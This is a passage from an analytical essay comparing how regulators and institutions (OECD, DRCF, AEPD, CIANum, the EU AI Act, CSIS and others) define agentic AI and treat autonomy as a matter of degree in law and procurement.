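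The DRCF cites the white paper for a smaller point, that an agent uses information within a loop of planning and acting, which lets it complete tasks "with limited supervision". It leaves out the white paper's word "direct" and the complexity of goals and environments. A footnote adds that people often still have to assess the actions an agent proposes. The DRCF also sets out five levels of autonomy, citing Feng and colleagues, but gives their terms new meanings. For example, Feng and colleagues use "operator" for the user's role at the lowest level, where the user does most of the work. In the DRCF's scheme, the operator is the AI at the middle level, where it handles a limited job, such as an expense claim, from start to finish.

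Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the shortest definition in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It defines an AI agent as any AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal." Taken alone, this definition is broad enough to include a chatbot that translates a menu, yet it excludes a driverless car that runs on other kinds of model.

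The AEPD gives a more useful list of characteristics: autonomy, perception, action, proactivity, planning and reasoning, and memory and adaptability. An agent has each "to a greater or lesser degree". The AEPD calls technological reality "a grayscale", a view close to the white paper's. It also explains that an agent can adjust to a user's reactions by storing information in its memory, without any change to its language model. By that account, a system with frozen weights can still be adaptable, which is the reading that made the most sense of the 2023 definition.

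France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, the CIANum, uses one definition for both "AI agent" and "agentic AI". As quoted by Darous, it describes a computer program that can use AI models to make decisions or carry out actions, and to coordinate them. The definition doesn't require a goal, complexity or a particular level of supervision, so an email filter that moves spam to a folder would probably qualify. The council's *Artificial Intelligence in the Agentic Age* (2026) presents the promise of such systems as being able to delegate a series of tasks to them, which is hardly possible with an email filter.

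The council classifies systems mainly by five levels of autonomy, from following rules written in advance to completing a task without anyone intervening in the intermediate decisions. Darous thinks agents built on generative models have not yet reached the highest level, which seems too cautious if the wording is taken literally. The coding agent that ran forty commands with approvals turned off had no human involved in its intermediate decisions, and it was doing an ordinary repair job. The French scale measures only how little people are involved, so it can put a short, easy task on the same level as a month of difficult work.

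Darous also points out that people often use the term "conversational agent" for everything from the simplest chatbots to systems connected to outside tools. He considers behaviour agentic once a system can take action and change the state of something outside itself, such as another company's application. This is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy, which the 2023 definition leaves out.

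Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises government departments on technology, puts agents on "a spectrum of autonomy". It describes agentic AI systems as adding a layer that coordinates "one or more agents", governs their use of tools and embeds human oversight. The agency therefore treats oversight as part of an agentic system, while under the 2023 definition a system is more agentic if it can work without oversight. The two are compatible if oversight means a person who can step in but rarely needs to. A department that adopted the Australian wording would still have to say how agentic a system is when someone removes the oversight.

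*Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper on a Singapore government website, describes systems that plan, act and interact with tools or other agents "semi-autonomously without human prompting or supervision". "Semi-autonomously" conflicts with the rest of the phrase, since a system that works without any prompting or supervision sounds fully autonomous. "Limited" supervision, as in the 2023 definition, would have removed the conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, but that description doesn't include complex goals.

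The United States government has concentrated on standards. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026) summarises a February panel at which Austin Mayron, acting director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described his agency's work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agency had started an initiative on voluntary standards for AI agents and asked the public for information about agent security. Much of this work can be done without a precise definition, because anyone who gives a model access to a payment system has to protect that access, whether or not the system is highly agentic.

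The table compares the main wordings with the 2023 definition.

| Source | Does agentic AI need several agents? | Does it need a language or other foundation model? | Where degree comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 definition | No | No | Agenticness is itself a degree |
| OECD | Generally | No | Agents have "a degree of autonomy" |
| DRCF | Yes | No | Five levels of autonomy |
| ICO, January 2026 | No | Yes | Depends on the tools |
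| AEPD | No | Yes | Each characteristic comes in degrees |
| CIANum | No | No, but it needs some AI model | Five levels of autonomy |

Three of the five official definitions in the table don't require "orchestrated multi-agent collaboration", although Inria (2026), the French research institute for computer science, reported finding it in every definition it reviewed. All five include some form of autonomy. None makes the difficulty of the goal, by human standards, part of what "agentic" means, although the OECD comes close with "complex objectives".

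### How a matter of degree enters the AI Act

Most of these papers are guidance or background, but the European Union's AI Act is binding, and it regulates AI agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that agents are not a separate category under the Act. Because people use the term for different kinds of things, the Commission says only that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of tasks) and will be an AI system. In its view, the Act's definitions of those two terms are enough to cover agents. It adds that "agentic AI" sometimes refers to combinations of several agents, and that its thinking is still preliminary.

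*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) defends this approach. Legislators defined an AI system by what it does so that they wouldn't have to update the definition for every new design. The features that set agents apart, such as choosing tools and planning over several steps, increase risks that the existing rules already address in principle.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the AI Act's definition of an AI system may not capture agents' autonomous actions, according to *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Act covers systems that generate "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and buying a plane ticket is not obviously any of these. But the words "such as" leave the list open. A language model also acts by producing a tool call, which is a piece of text, and choosing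 to buy the ticket is a decision in the ordinary sense. The OECD includes the same list in its own definition of an AI system and treats an agent's actions as outputs in its working paper. Lagodinsky's concern is therefore more a reason for the Commission to state its reading clearly than a sign that agents fall outside the law.

The definition itself treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, lists "varying levels of autonomy" among the definition's seven main elements. This phrase does little to distinguish between agents, because a system needs only some autonomy to qualify.

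If an agent counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act, many of its maker's duties depend on how people will use it. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation by any system. Since August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents meant to interact with people or generate content. Further requirements for "high-risk" systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so an agent that filters job applications would normally have to meet these requirements even if it only followed a simple procedure, while a coding agent with far more agenticness might not.

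That method depends on how a system is used, and a general-purpose model has no particular use. The same model could filter applicants at one company and order baking supplies at another. For these models, the Act's test is instead whether the model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or society. A company's legal duties can therefore depend on the degree of risk its model poses.

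The Act presumes that a model has the relevant "high-impact" capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, such as evaluations of the model, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it has access to. The Commission says that the level of autonomy or the use of tools can be "decisive".

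This point in the annex is closer to the 2023 definition than most official definitions of agentic AI are. The number of tasks corresponds to the range of goals, adapting to new tasks corresponds to adaptability, and autonomy is close to independent execution. Like the white paper, the annex has no formula for combining these factors.

Suppose two companies each train a model with half the computation that would trigger the presumption. One model translates documents very well, while the other can run a laboratory's computers for a day, recover from unexpected faults and write its own tools. The Commission would have much better grounds for designating the second model, and its company would then have to assess and manage systemic risks, including those from the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. The annex sets no threshold for autonomy, such as a minimum number of hours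 a model can work alone, so the Commission has to decide, give its reasons and defend them if the company objects.

So the law can use a property that comes in degrees without anyone having found the point where agency begins, as long as an official has the authority to choose a cut-off. The insurer comparing two agents in the earlier example didn't have that authority. This approach makes the law less predictable, because a company can estimate how much computation training will take before it spends any money, but it can't know in advance how much autonomy an official will consider too much.

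The Commission also has to judge a model, but agenticness depends largely on both the model and its scaffold. The ICO notes that the same model can be much more or less agentic depending on its tools. Other companies may add tools after the designation. Testing a model with a poor scaffold would make it look safer than it is, just as GPT-5.6 Sol looked much less adaptable when its scaffold kept deleting its reasoning. The Commission would do better to test a model in the strongest setup its customers could reasonably build.

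Outside the EU, the law firm Slaughter and May notes in its summary of the ICO's report that agentic AI has no legal definition. However, the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, on electronic signatures and contracts, defines a similar concept. Its "electronic agent" is a computer program or other automated means that acts or responds independently, without a person reviewing the action at the time. A contract isn't invalid merely because such an agent helped to make it, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the person who would be bound.

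This definition doesn't require complex goals or environments, so a simple program that reorders printer paper meets it. Its main condition is very close to the test for direct supervision, which is whether someone can step in before an action takes effect. A court needs only that condition to decide whether an automated order can be a valid contract. The assistant that bought the ticket to Japan would be an electronic agent if nobody checked the purchase first, and its user couldn't escape the contract just because software had made it.

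### Whether governments need a definition

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, thinks that governments have left too much of the work of defining AI agents to companies. *Lost in Definition*, by Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen, compares how leading firms describe agents and finds that autonomy is the only feature they all require, but that they disagree even about autonomy. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a chatbot for a sonnet has used a rudimentary agent.

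CSIS expects this vagueness to harm American defence agencies in three areas. Testers can't design a standard test for "agents" if the word covers everything from a fixed script to a system that plans by itself. Buyers who ask for "agentic capabilities" can receive very different products that all satisfy the contract. And officials may check whether a system performs its task well but overlook how it changes the work of the people around it.

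If an army asks for an agentic system to manage fuel supplies, one company might offer a chatbot that drafts orders for an officer to sign, while another might offer a system that sends tankers by itself. Both could meet the requirement as written, and the army might test the autonomous system as if it were the chatbot. CSIS warns that a company can also avoid scrutiny by calling a powerful system a simple assistant.

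CSIS proposes classifying AI systems by what they do within an organisation, rather than rewording the definition of "agentic". Officials would record, among other things, where in a decision process the system is used, what it may start without approval, whether it works with people or other agents, and who is responsible for its actions. Sellers would have to supply this information in an "agent capability sheet". Systems with high autonomy and access to critical equipment would undergo demanding tests, while advisory tools would undergo lighter ones.

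The organisation is worth examining because a system can matter a great deal without acting alone. CSIS gives the example of a planning assistant that only suggests courses of action. If junior officers stop questioning its suggestions, the staff may debate less and no longer know whether they or the system are to blame for a bad plan. Under the 2023 definition, the assistant's agenticness would be the same before and after this change, but CSIS's questions would at least give someone a reason to notice it.

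The proposal is sensible, but CSIS bases its case for urgency mainly on what might happen. It writes that procurement documents "may increasingly" ask for agentic capabilities and that buyers may receive "glorified chatbots", but it doesn't describe a purchase that went wrong for this reason. Its remedy also shows that the army could have avoided the fuel problem without defining "agentic", by writing in the contract that the system must, or must not, send tankers without approval.

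Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same confusion. They summarise an October 2025 workshop of more than 40 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. Like Shavit and colleagues, they prefer to treat agency as a spectrum. They see little value in forcing everyone to accept one definition, since renaming a system doesn't change what it can do. They would rather ask what functions the system performs, how it can fail and what effects follow. A definition based on today's technology could also tie the rules to an outdated idea of agents.

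European and British regulators already work partly in this way. The AEPD uses the example of an agent that notices a trip in an employee's calendar and books the travel. It advises starting the data protection analysis by imagining that an office assistant or an outside travel agency did the same job. The analyst first asks which data the job requires and who may see them, as in the other two cases, and then considers what the agent changes. The four DRCF regulators agree that existing British law applies to agents. A shopping assistant could concern all four at once, through data protection, financial regulation, online safety and consumer rights, and none of them has to decide first whether it is agentic.

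This works well for rules about outcomes, such as a misused medical record or an unfair charge, but less well for rules about agents themselves. If a government wants every agent to have an off switch, or wants companies to register the agents they run, someone has to specify which systems are agents. CSIS has the same problem, because it wants its classification to apply to new defence programmes that involve "planning, acting, or tool use", which is itself a rough and broad definition of an agent.

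Tabassi and colleagues can't avoid definitions entirely either. They start from the principle that "we cannot govern what we cannot measure", and they recommend borrowing methods from psychology and medicine, including checks that a measure captures the intended concept. Checking a measure of autonomy this way requires first defining autonomy. If one laboratory counts how often people intervene and another counts how often an agent needs them to, the two may rank the same agents in opposite orders. A government will still have to choose between those two counts even if it decides not to define "agent".
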